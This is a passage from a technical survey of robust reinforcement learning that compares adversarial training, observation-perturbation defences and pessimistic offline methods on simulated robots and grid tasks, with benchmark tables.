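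| M2TD3 with drift limit, vanilla | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with drift limit, stacked | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| M2TD3 with drift limit, oracle | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The drift limit made RARL much better on every measure. But with the limit, vanilla RARL only matched domain randomization, a simpler method, and the two also scored similarly on most of the individual robots. This may be because an adversary that can barely move the parameters adds little to the variation between episodes.

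M2TD3 with the drift limit clearly beat domain randomization on average. Zouitine and colleagues attribute such gains to dropping an unrealistically broad set. That explanation does not fit M2TD3 well, because Tanabe and colleagues designed it for fixed parameters, and letting them drift enlarges the set. Besides changing the set, Zouitine and colleagues also replaced M2TD3's several candidates with a single adversary network.

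Policies trained with the drift limit have almost the same scores in the first and last columns, so the slow adversary apparently did little more harm than the fixed parameter settings did on average. The worst fixed setting is a much harder test, and the drift limit hardly helped M2TD3 there. The table below gives the unscaled scores for the worst fixed setting.

| Robot | TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | M2TD3 with drift limit, vanilla |
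|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 20 | 2,323 | −271 |
| Half-cheetah | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 | 3,287 |
| Hopper | 69 | 245 | 274 | 333 |
| Humanoid | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 | 73,428 |
| Walker | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 | 2,604 |

The drift limit gave the best score on four robots, but on the ant it did worse than training with no adversary. The original M2TD3 would have been a far better choice for someone who needed a four-legged robot to work at every setting. The oracle version, which gives the agent the true parameters, also failed on the ant, scoring only 121, even though it is the only version with a convergence proof.

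Fixed parameters are a special case of drifting ones, so an exact solution to the oracle problem would perform at least as well at any fixed setting as it is guaranteed to when drift starts from that setting. These failures therefore probably come from the limits of neural network training, including how often training visited the worst settings.

The average scores are only a rough guide. They give a lot of weight to robots on which TD3 and M2TD3 score similarly, and M2TD3's unscaled drift score for the humanoid is slightly lower than TD3's (102,839 against 104,877), which is inconsistent with the scaled scores.

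In another test, the parameters moved in a straight line from random starting values to an extreme combination. On the hopper, M2TD3 scored 970, well below ordinary TD3's 1,722. The vanilla version with the drift limit scored 2,228. On the ant, domain randomization scored 7,713, slightly better than both vanilla versions.

### Forces that cannot reverse suddenly

The same idea applies to forces and other disturbances. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) object to adversaries that can blow a strong wind to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. They limit each disturbance to a size of ε and the change between consecutive disturbances to a smaller amount, usually ε/5. At ε/5, reversing a full push takes at least ten steps. A limit of 2ε or more on the change would have no effect, because two disturbances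 of size ε or less can't differ by more than 2ε.

Their training method, GRAD, keeps a collection of policies and a collection of adversaries. It repeatedly works out the best mixture of each, then trains a new policy against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of policies, and adds both to the collections. They prove that this approaches an equilibrium if the agent has finitely many actions and the task has a fixed length. The simulated robots have continuous actions, so the proof does not cover the experiments.

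When adversaries disturbed the humanoid's actions, GRAD scored 17% higher than the other robust methods against unrestricted adversaries and 40% higher against adversaries with the limit on changes. It performed about as well as the other methods without an adversary. These results don't isolate the benefit of the narrower set, because GRAD also trains differently.

Liang and colleagues tested a trained adversary that altered what the agent observed, and found that loosening the limit made the adversary less effective against an earlier robust method. Allowing more attacks cannot make the worst one less harmful, so the less restricted adversary must have failed to find it, probably because it had more possibilities to search. The limit steers the search towards steady pushes in one direction, which are often a good way to topple a robot.

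A policy's score against a trained adversary is only an upper limit on its true worst-case performance, because a better adversary might lower the score. The score can therefore make a policy look safer than it is, unlike the scaled bound on μ in control theory, which can underestimate robustness but not overestimate it.

### Several adversaries instead of one

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argue that a single adversary may not represent the uncertainty set during training. In their example, a robot walks east in a strong wind from either the north or the south. If it trains against one adversary that always blows wind from the north, it learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south.

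Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaning into the wind earns 10, leaning the wrong way earns 0 and walking carefully upright earns 6. Walking upright is the robust choice, but alternating training might never reach it. The robot leans north, the adversary switches to a south wind, the robot leans south, and the adversary switches back. If the robot instead faces two adversaries in turn, one for each direction, leaning either way earns 5 on average and walking upright earns 6.

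Vinitsky and colleagues trained each policy against one, three or five adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. The adversary added its own commands to the robot's, with up to a quarter of the robot's strength. A hopper policy trained against one adversary did very badly when the researchers paired it with adversaries from other training runs, while policies trained against three held up.

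They then tested the policies on eight versions of each robot, giving different combinations of its parts the highest or lowest friction in a chosen range. These changes probably lay outside the set of disturbances that the adversaries could produce.

| Training method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
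| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Using three adversaries instead of one improved the scores on all three robots, though only slightly on the ant. The rules for what an adversary may do were the same throughout, so the gain came from covering the uncertainty set better. Adding more adversaries eventually stopped helping on the hopper, perhaps because a fixed amount of training was split among more of them.

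In a separate set of tests with altered friction and mass, the hopper trained against one adversary did slightly worse than the one trained with none, whereas Pinto and colleagues had found that a single adversary helped. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from where the adversary could act, since Pinto's team had chosen the points of attack by hand.

### Averaging over the set

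All these methods narrow the set or search it better, but they keep the worst-case objective. The alternative is to keep a broad set and change the objective. In the two-road example from the first section, the safe action has a reward of 5 and the risky one has a reward of 10 − 4a − 4b. Suppose a and b can each take any value from 0 to 1, with no single storm linking them. The average below treats all values as equally likely and independent, and regret is the reward lost compared with the best action for the damage that occurs.

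| Action | Worst payoff | Average payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The worst-case objective favours the safe action, while the other two favour the risky one. Changing the objective therefore leads to the same decision as adding the coupling and requires no knowledge of how storms behave, but it gives up the guarantee of 5.

Domain randomization trains for average performance and needs no adversary, so it avoids the instability of training one. In Tanabe and colleagues' 19 tasks, it had a better average score than M2TD3 on 13. M2TD3 had the better worst-case score on 13 tasks, and domain randomization had the better one on the other six, even though it does not train for the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that this is because worst-case training is less stable.

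An average can also hide poor performance in part of the range. Vinitsky and colleagues used domain randomization to train the half-cheetah with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value, then tested it on the same range. The resulting policy scored 3,864, compared with 5,659 for a policy trained only with normal friction. It had learned to run well on slippery floors but did badly elsewhere. When they changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. A policy trained on the first range could have scored higher by ignoring the variation, so they attribute part of the failure to the difficulty of the optimization.

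The shape of the uncertainty set still matters when the objective is an average. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on widely different conditions may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot. It recommends first measuring the robot as accurately as practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain, with plausible ranges and with the dependencies between parameters. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses domain randomization throughout a training process that handles several kinds of uncertainty.

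### Between the average and the worst case

*Soft-robust* objectives give more weight to bad cases without considering only the worst one. One is *conditional value at risk*, the average payoff in the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x. In the two-road example, the risky action's average payoff in the worst 10% of cases is about 3.2, so the safe action is better by this measure. The risky action becomes better when x is above about 63.

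Pinto and colleagues used this measure to motivate RARL, arguing that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller fraction of cases. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) instead weakens the adversary by making its actions partly random. If the adversary acts completely at random, the problem becomes ordinary learning and the resulting policy is less robust.

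In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) train a policy on a collection of simulated models, choosing a model more often when the policy earns less in it. Each model gets a Boltzmann weight, proportional to exp(−return/temperature). If a policy earns 100, 90 and 50 in three models and the temperature is 20, the models get 7%, 11% and 82% of the weight. A very high temperature weights the models almost equally, as in domain randomization, while a temperature near zero puts nearly all the weight on the model with the lowest return. The adversary in Hansen and Sargent's approach to model misspecification shifts probabilities in the same way, with λ as the temperature.

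Kim and Sreenath also train an adversary network to worsen individual runs, with a limit on how far it can depart from the model. They report that the combination outperformed other robust methods and coped better with conditions not used in training.

Softening the objective does not always have the intended effect. Tanabe and colleagues designed a soft version of M2TD3 to improve average performance by giving up some worst-case performance. Its average score was higher than the original's on only 9 of the 19 tasks, and its worst-case score was also higher on 9.

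New methods increasingly mix these approaches. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for comparing robust learning algorithms, includes RARL, domain randomization, and SPiDR, which combines domain randomization with a penalty for actions whose results differ widely across the simulated models.

### Regret and unsolvable mazes

A broad set can contain cases in which no policy can succeed. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and must find a goal in a grid, while an adversary places the agent, the goal and the obstacles. The adversary's best move is to wall off the goal. Every policy then gets no reward, so worst-case training gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

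Minimizing the largest regret avoids this. No policy can earn anything in an unsolvable maze, so none has any regret there. The mazes that matter are those that the agent fails but another policy could solve.

Calculating regret exactly would require the best policy for every maze. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a method they named PAIRED, which trains a second agent, the *antagonist*, alongside the main one, the *protagonist*. Both attempt each maze, and regret is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The adversary and the antagonist are trained to increase this difference, and the protagonist is trained to reduce it. Agents score higher for faster solutions, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

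Five trained agents each made ten attempts at human-designed mazes they had never seen. The table gives the success rates on the two hardest.

| Training objective | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random grids | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case | 10% | 0% |
| Regret | 40% | 18% |

Random grids rarely contain anything like a corridor, so domain randomization gave the agent little practice at following one. On easier tests, such as grids with more or fewer obstacles than in training, the methods' results were much closer.

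Dennis and colleagues found a similar problem when they let an adversary twist the hopper's joints and raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the worst-case adversary made the task impossible, and the reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The regret-based adversary had to leave the task solvable, and the policy trained against it coped better with changes in mass and force.

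If the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist are jointly doing as well as they can, the protagonist provably minimizes its largest regret. Its policy is then sure to succeed wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. But training may not reach this equilibrium. If neither agent can solve a difficult but solvable maze, their estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building it.

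A designer could instead remove the unsolvable cases from the set. This is easy for a grid, because a computer can quickly check whether any path leads to the goal. It is much harder to list the sequences of twists that leave a hopper some way to stay upright. Using regret makes this list unnecessary, but the designer still needs a structured set to exclude solvable cases that never occur in practice. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* combines regret with structured sets for Markov decision processes, by minimizing the largest regret without assuming that errors are independent for each state and action.

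## Agents whose observations are perturbed

An adversary can push a simulated robot or change its mass, but it can also leave the robot and its surroundings alone and alter only what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS. If the reported position is slightly wrong, the car can hit a wall even though the car and the road behave exactly as modelled.

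### One radius for every feature

The agent observes a list of numbers, or *features*, such as a robot's height, joint angles and speeds. The usual uncertainty set lets the adversary change every feature by up to the same amount ε. If s is the true state and ŝ is the reading, the set is

B(s) = all ŝ with |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

This is an *L∞ ball*, named after the norm that measures a list by its largest entry. For robots, researchers first rescale the features so their units are comparable, but the scale depends on how much each feature varies, not on how accurate its sensor is.

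Suppose a cart rolls at 1 m/s and reports its position and velocity every tenth of a second, with ε = 0.05 for both. Its true positions at two consecutive steps are 2.00 m and 2.10 m. The adversary can report 2.05 m both times, so that the cart seems to have stopped, and still report a velocity of 1.05 m/s.

If the cart calculates its velocity from successive positions, it cannot produce these readings. Two equal positions would give a velocity of zero, an error of 1 m/s, which is far outside the ball. So the ball includes readings that cannot occur together and leaves out the velocity error that two equal positions would cause. To keep the velocity error within 0.05 m/s, the position error could change by at most 0.005 m between readings.

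Links like this can matter in practice. *Continuous Jumping of a Parallel Wire-Driven Monopedal Robot RAMIEL Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares controllers for a one-legged robot in simulation. Noise in the measured muscle lengths made the two controllers that relied on joint velocities perform much worse, while one that used sequences of joint angles performed best.

### The state-adversarial decision process

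Zhang and colleagues called their model a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. In each state s, the adversary picks a reading from B(s). The agent acts on the reading, but the reward and the next state depend on s. The worst-case value of a fixed policy therefore satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the sum over a of π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The adversary chooses a reading for each state independently, so the set is rectangular and repeating this calculation converges.

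Finding the best policy is harder than in a robust MDP, where the agent knows which state it is in. When observations are perturbed, two states can produce the same reading, and an action that suits one may be bad in the other. Zhang and colleagues proved that, among policies that use only the current reading, there may be none that is best in every state. Randomizing can help. In their three-state example, the adversary can make the ordinary optimal policy choose the wrong action every time and earn nothing, while a policy that acts at random still earns something.

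They also proved that an attack does little harm if the policy acts almost identically on every reading in the ball. Their training method therefore penalizes the largest change in behaviour that any reading in the ball can cause. SA-PPO adds this penalty to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. On a simulated humanoid with a ball of radius 0.075, PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the worst of five attacks. The better of two versions of SA-PPO scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the worst attack.

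The theorem itself guarantees very little in such tasks. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrected a constant in it. With γ = 0.99, the corrected theorem guarantees nothing unless the attack shifts the agent's action probabilities by less than about one percentage point on average.

Among later methods, ATLA, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains an attacker alongside the agent. Radial trains the agent on an upper bound on its loss over the ball, and WocaR favours actions that remain good under attack. Andam and colleagues found that adding the SA-PPO penalty to Radial or WocaR improved scores under attack on all three robots they tested.

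### Scores as the radius grows

In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) attacked trained agents at four perturbation radii. The table gives their results for the half-cheetah under the most harmful of four attacks. The scores are discounted, so they are much smaller than whole-episode totals.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 422 | 337 | 168 | 100 | 22 |
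| SA-PPO | 349 | 349 | 348 | 340 | 338 |
| ATLA | 346 | 313 | 244 | 174 | 87 |
| WocaR | 331 | 325 | 323 | 301 | 287 |

Without an attack, the three robust agents scored 17% to 21% lower than PPO. On the two-legged walker, however, SA-PPO and WocaR scored slightly higher than PPO, so robust training does not always lower the score.

Andam and colleagues searched harder for weaknesses, using 2,328 attackers against each agent on each robot. On the walker at a radius of 0.05, WocaR without the extra penalty scored 6,403 unattacked but 185 in its worst result under attack. Their own best method scored 13% lower unattacked, at 5,585, but 4,644 in its worst result. The trade-off was worse on the hopper, where the agent with the best attacked score had 1,487 under attack and 2,617 without, while one trained with only the SA-PPO penalty had 1,129 and 3,555.

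The method adjusts the weight on robustness during training to keep the estimated drop in score from an attack below a chosen fraction of the score without an attack. A stricter limit did not always help. On the half-cheetah task, tightening it from 20% to 10% cut the score of one version of the method under one type of attack from 4,680 to 888.

### Ruling out states with earlier readings

An agent that remembers its readings and actions can discard states that do not fit them. Suppose a robot's position reading is 1.0, with an error of up to 0.25, so the robot is between 0.75 and 1.25. It moves forward by exactly 0.5, which puts it between 1.25 and 1.75. If the next reading is 1.7, that reading alone places the robot between 1.45 and 1.95, but combining it with the earlier range narrows this to between 1.45 and 1.75.

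Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, using a task in which an agent moves around a square, looking for gold and avoiding bombs. Two cautious agents chose the action with the best worst-case value. One considered every state in the ball around the current reading, and the other considered only a box of states that fitted its history.

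| Agent | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.08 | −20.75 |
| Cautious, whole ball | −0.55 | −26.02 |
| Cautious, states that fit the history | 3.67 | 1.98 |

The broad set lowered the clean score and gave no protection. Training was partly responsible, because the network trained with the ball scored only 0.58 even when it saw the true state and acted without caution. The box lowered performance only slightly and made the agent much safer, but it required an exact model of how the agent moves.

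In another test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart. When its velocity readings were correct, it used its history to narrow the range of possible cart positions from 0.10 to about 0.009 on average. But if a position sensor always reads 0.05 too high, its readings are consistent with each other, so the range does not shrink.

Memory also helps less when the radius is large. With constant errors in the pole's angle and speed, the cautious agent balanced the pole for the full 500 steps at radii of up to 0.05, but for only 140 steps at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15. These are averages over just two trained networks.

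Even the smaller set can be too conservative. On a grid of 25 cells, where a reading could be off by one cell, the agent still had to consider between three and four cells on average when it was not under attack. It became so cautious that it ran out of time in 70% of these episodes. Its average score without attacks was −687, compared with 7 for the ordinary agent. It was also less safe than it first appeared, averaging −159 against attackers that knew only its true position but −435 against attackers that could also see which cells it was considering.

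### Different bounds for different features

Chen and colleagues kept the features independent but gave each its own bound. They first added a constant error to one of the hopper's features at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle had no noticeable effect on the hopper's total reward of about 3,550, but the same error in the torso's angular velocity reduced the reward to 415.

Their uncertainty set, PD-NUUS, lets feature i move by up to rᵢ(s), which also depends on the current state. A robot about to fall may tolerate less error than one standing firmly. They look for the largest such set that keeps the worst loss of discounted reward below a chosen tolerance β:

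maximize the average of r₁(s) + … + rₘ(s), subject to worst loss ≤ β.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies the related problem of how large the error in an agent's probabilistic model of its sensors can be while the loss stays below a threshold.

Solving Chen and colleagues' problem exactly would require knowing where every possible attack leads the agent. They instead use the states that the agent visits without an attack, and add a penalty, weighted by a number α, for attacks that greatly change its behaviour. They then approximate the harm in each state by

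sum over i of [ gᵢrᵢ + ½mᵢrᵢ² ],

where gᵢ is how quickly an error in feature i starts to do harm and mᵢ is how quickly that harm accelerates. The average of this sum can be at most (1 − γ)β. As long as no bound hits its upper or lower limit, the best bounds are

rᵢ = (κ − gᵢ)/mᵢ,

with κ chosen to use up the whole allowance.

For example, suppose there is a single state and two features, with g = 0, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4. If γ = 0.99 and β = 40, the allowance is 0.4. This gives κ = 0.8, so the bounds are 0.8 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. An L∞ ball with the same estimated harm would have a radius of 0.4 for both. The new set therefore allows larger errors than the ball in the first feature, which matters less, and smaller errors in the second.

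Chen and colleagues calculated new bounds at every step of each test. They tested PPO, SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, with four training runs each. Across the twelve combinations of agent and robot, the largest loss ranged from 0.6 to 253.5 with an L∞ radius of 0.10, and from 2.7 to 60.5 with a tolerance of 20. Across the four tolerances they tried, the loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 of 48 cases. The worst miss was a loss of 128 with a tolerance of 40.

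This control depends on choosing α well for each agent and robot. For WocaR on the hopper with a tolerance of 40, the loss was 189 at α = 0.15 and 22 at α = 0.20.

### A low loss does not mean a robust agent

PD-NUUS evaluates trained agents but does not improve them. Chen and colleagues leave its use in training to future work.

A small loss under PD-NUUS does not show that an agent is robust, because the method sets the bounds to keep the loss small. On the half-cheetah, PPO lost 399 with an L∞ radius of 0.20 but only 34 under PD-NUUS with a tolerance of 40. WocaR lost 44 in both tests, so comparing only the PD-NUUS losses would make PPO look more robust. The bounds are more informative. On the hopper, all three robust agents tolerated larger errors than PPO in nearly every feature.

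Even the bounds need careful interpretation, because the method maximizes their total. It can enlarge the set by allowing large errors, up to a fixed limit of 2.5, in a feature the agent ignores. The structured singular value also describes how much error a system can withstand, but it requires the engineer to fix the error structure in advance.

Discounted reward can also understate the damage from an attack. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps ahead counts for only 5% of its value. On the hopper with a tolerance of 40, one attack lowered SA-PPO's discounted reward by 12% but its total reward by 63%.

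The bounds also don't account for how likely errors are. A feature gets a narrow bound because errors in it are harmful, even if its sensor is poor, so an engineer would still have to compare each bound with the sensor's accuracy. Because the features remain independent, the set can still include positions and velocities that contradict each other. Chen and colleagues leave correlations between features to future work.

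### Natural errors and deliberate attacks

Removing contradictory readings makes sense if the errors come from ordinary sensors, but an attacker who controls the agent's observations can send any numbers, including contradictory ones. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Illusory Attacks* that large attacks are feasible in practice and that robust training can fail against them. They see the risk of detection as the main limit on such an attacker.

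Random errors and attacks can differ greatly in severity even within the same ball. At a radius of 0.20 on the half-cheetah, random errors reduced PPO's discounted reward by 24%, while the worst attack reduced it by 95%. But random errors are not always mild. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports that a PPO agent in a simulated navigation task failed in 10.6% of episodes without observation noise, 25.5% with noise of up to 0.05 and 31.8% with noise of up to 0.10.

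The choice of set therefore depends on what the designer expects to cause the errors:

| Cause of the errors | Suitable uncertainty set |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sensor noise | A bound for each sensor based on its accuracy, with links between features calculated from the same measurements |
| A badly calibrated sensor | An offset that stays constant or drifts slowly |
| An attacker who controls one sensor | Large errors in the features that depend on it, and ordinary noise elsewhere |
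| An attacker who controls every reading | An L∞ ball or a larger set, limited by what would trigger an alarm |

If an attacker can act only briefly, a cap on the total error over an episode may fit better than a cap on each step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) calculates guarantees for such sets. For instance, if the absolute errors in one feature can total at most 1, the attacker can shift it by 0.05 for 20 steps or by 0.5 for two.

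An agent designed for sensor noise may lose all its protection if it faces an attacker instead. When no state fits both the history and the latest reading, Venkatesh and colleagues' agent on the 25-cell grid treats the reading as correct. This never happened in their logged runs, because every attacker stayed within the assumed radius. An attacker who ignored that radius could deliberately send a contradictory reading, and the agent would act on it without caution.

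## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

*Offline reinforcement learning* looks for a good policy using a fixed dataset of past states, actions and rewards. A hospital, for example, may have only its past records to learn a better treatment policy from, because trying untested treatments on patients would be too dangerous. Unlike a robot training in a simulator, an offline agent can't try an action to see its result, so the learning method has to set how much it relies on value estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

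These estimates, written Q(s, a), predict the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. If ten rarely tried actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. An agent that could try the action would soon discover the error, but an offline agent can't, so the error remains and spreads through the Bellman equation to every state that leads there.

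### The lowest estimate for each action

A common remedy is to train several neural networks on the same data. Their estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, as *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The SAC-N algorithm trains N networks and scores each action by the lowest of their N estimates.

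Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that using the lowest estimate of each action's value, as SAC-N does, amounts to planning against a box-shaped uncertainty set. In such a set, the value q(a) of each action can lie anywhere between its lowest and highest estimates, whatever the values of the other actions. A policy that takes action a with probability π(a) has an expected value equal to the sum of π(a)q(a) over all actions. Because no probability is negative, this sum is smallest when every q(a) equals its lowest estimate.

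The trouble is that the lowest estimates for different actions may come from different networks. Suppose four networks estimate the values of two actions, A and B:

| Network | Action A | Action B | Even mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the box, both actions can be worth 2 at once, although no network has that pair of values. The *convex hull* of the estimates is a smaller set that contains only the four pairs and their weighted averages. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number being averaged, so a policy's worst value over the hull is the lowest value that any single network gives it. For the even mix, this is 4.

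With an ellipsoid, each policy's worst value is m − kσ, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four networks' values for that policy, and k is the radius. The smallest ellipsoid of this kind that contains all four pairs has k = √2. For the even mix, m is 5 and σ is 0.71, so the worst value is again 4.

| Policy | Box | Hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 2 | 1.84 |
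| A three-quarters of the time | 2 | 3.5 | 3.20 |
| Even mix | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The box and the hull give the same result for a policy that always takes the same action. They differ only when the policy randomizes, because a network with a low value for A or B often has a high value for the other, which benefits a mix of the two. The ellipsoid extends slightly beyond the estimates, so it gives "always A" a lower value than the box does.

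If a third action is known to be worth 3, the agent chooses this safe action with the box, but chooses the even mix with the hull or the ellipsoid. The even mix is worth 5 on average over the networks. But the four networks may not cover every possibility. If A and B are really worth 2 each, the even mix is worth 2 instead of the supposed minimum of 4, and the safe action would have been better.

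### How the value update changes

Chenreddy and Delage's method, ERSAC, lets the designer choose the shape of the set. Like SAC-N, it builds on *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that adds a small bonus for randomizing. After a transition with reward r to state s′, it moves the value estimates towards

r + γ × [ min over q in U(s′) of the sum over a of π(a | s′) q(a) + bonus ].

This resembles the robust Bellman equation, except that U(s′) contains possible action values instead of transition probabilities. With a box, the algorithm takes the lowest estimate for each action and then averages these over the actions. With a hull, it averages each network's estimates over the actions and then takes the lowest average.

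The policy then improves against the worst values in the set. With a box, these values are the same for every policy, but with a hull they can change as the policy changes. If the policy in the example shifts towards A, the worst case becomes network 2, where B is worth more, and the next update shifts the policy back towards B. Chenreddy and Delage found that policies trained with the box became less random during training, and they suggest that these policies often settled too early on a poor choice.

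They calculate the ellipsoid from the mean and covariance of the networks' estimates and usually set its radius to include 90% of the networks. To avoid training an ensemble, they also use an *Epinet*, a single network with an extra random input. Different values of this input give different estimates, so the network represents a distribution over action values. If its output depends linearly on the random input, the distribution is normal, and they can calculate the mean and covariance directly instead of drawing samples.

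Disagreement between the networks is only a rough measure of the uncertainty due to limited data. All the networks in ERSAC learn from the same target, so they could eventually agree even where the data provide little information. Chenreddy and Delage note that the method needs some safeguard against this, such as stopping training early.

### Data from a cautious operator

A large dataset can still leave some actions almost untested. In Chenreddy and Delage's main example, a machine passes through ten states of wear. In each period, the operator either keeps it running or pays 100 to replace it. A risk-seeking operator replaces it at state 9, a risk-neutral one at state 7, and a risk-averse one at state 6.

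The researchers generated data from all three operators, each of which chose a random action 10% of the time. The cautious operator therefore keeps a machine running from state 6 onwards only 5% of the time. If the machine wore by exactly one state per period, going from state 6 to state 10 would take four such choices in a row, with a probability of one in 160,000. Collecting ten times as much data from this operator would still provide little information about running a badly worn machine.

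They tested the sets on this problem and three others. In RiverSwim, a small problem, the agent must swim against a current to reach the best reward. In CartPole it balances a pole on a cart, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. The table gives average scores over the three kinds of operator, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 the optimal or reference policy.

| Task and amount of data | Box | Hull | Ellipsoid from ensemble | Ellipsoid from Epinet |
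|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, 10 transitions per state | 84 | 86 | 90 | – |
| Machine, 100 per state | 97 | 96 | 95 | – |
| RiverSwim, 10 per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | – |
| RiverSwim, 100 per state | 96 | 97 | 98 | – |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| CartPole, 10,000 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 | 93 | 99 | 101 | 102 |
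| LunarLander, 100,000 | 98 | 100 | 104 | 106 |

The structured sets help most when data are scarce. The ellipsoid's advantage over the box, relative to the box's score, was largest in RiverSwim with risk-seeking data, where the ellipsoid scored 66 and the box 37. On the machine, the box did slightly better than the ellipsoid with 100 transitions per state. With only 10 transitions per state, no method matched the machine's operators, who averaged 93, so copying them would have been better.

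On LunarLander with 1,000 transitions, the hull gained only 5 points over the box, while the ellipsoid gained 28. The hull already excludes every combination that is not a weighted average of the networks' estimates, so most of the ellipsoid's gain probably has another source. It may come from leaving out the most extreme 10% of networks. On RiverSwim with the least data, reducing the coverage from 100% to 90% raised the ellipsoid's score from 55 to 60. The tests therefore don't separate the effects of the set's shape and size.

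The Epinet was also the fastest method. On LunarLander, it took 0.10 seconds per round of training, compared with 0.35 for the box and 0.56 for the ensemble ellipsoid.

The Epinet version outscored the box on all five Atari games, for instance by 49 to 33 on Seaquest. Its advantage over other offline learning methods was much less clear. CQL, which lowers the values of actions outside the data, scored highest on Breakout and Pong. IQL, which learns only from actions in the data, scored highest on Q\*bert. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and the differences between the best methods were small compared with the variation between runs.

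### When a box is the better shape

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, reach almost the opposite conclusion in a simpler problem. The agent makes a single decision, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Li, Ma and Srebro rescale the weights so that their estimation errors are uncorrelated, then compare a box in these coordinates with an ellipsoid. The box's guarantee is never worse than the ellipsoid's, apart from a logarithmic factor.

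Suppose there are 100 weights. If all of them matter equally to the best policy, the two guarantees are about the same. If only one matters, the guaranteed limit on the loss is about ten times larger with the ellipsoid, because its radius has to allow for errors in all 100.

The two results are compatible because the boxes have different axes. When the agent estimates each action's reward from separate data, the errors are independent, and Li, Ma and Srebro's box reduces to taking a lower limit for each action. In the example with four networks, the estimates for A and B tend to move in opposite directions. A box that limits their sum to between 8 and 12, and their difference to between −6 and 6, also guarantees 4 for the even mix. So a box can work well if its axes match how the errors vary.

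### Links between states

ERSAC links the values of different actions in the same state, but the adversary still chooses separately in each state. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) links the states as well. For each policy, the method keeps every value function that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data and finds the lowest value that any of them gives to the starting state. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

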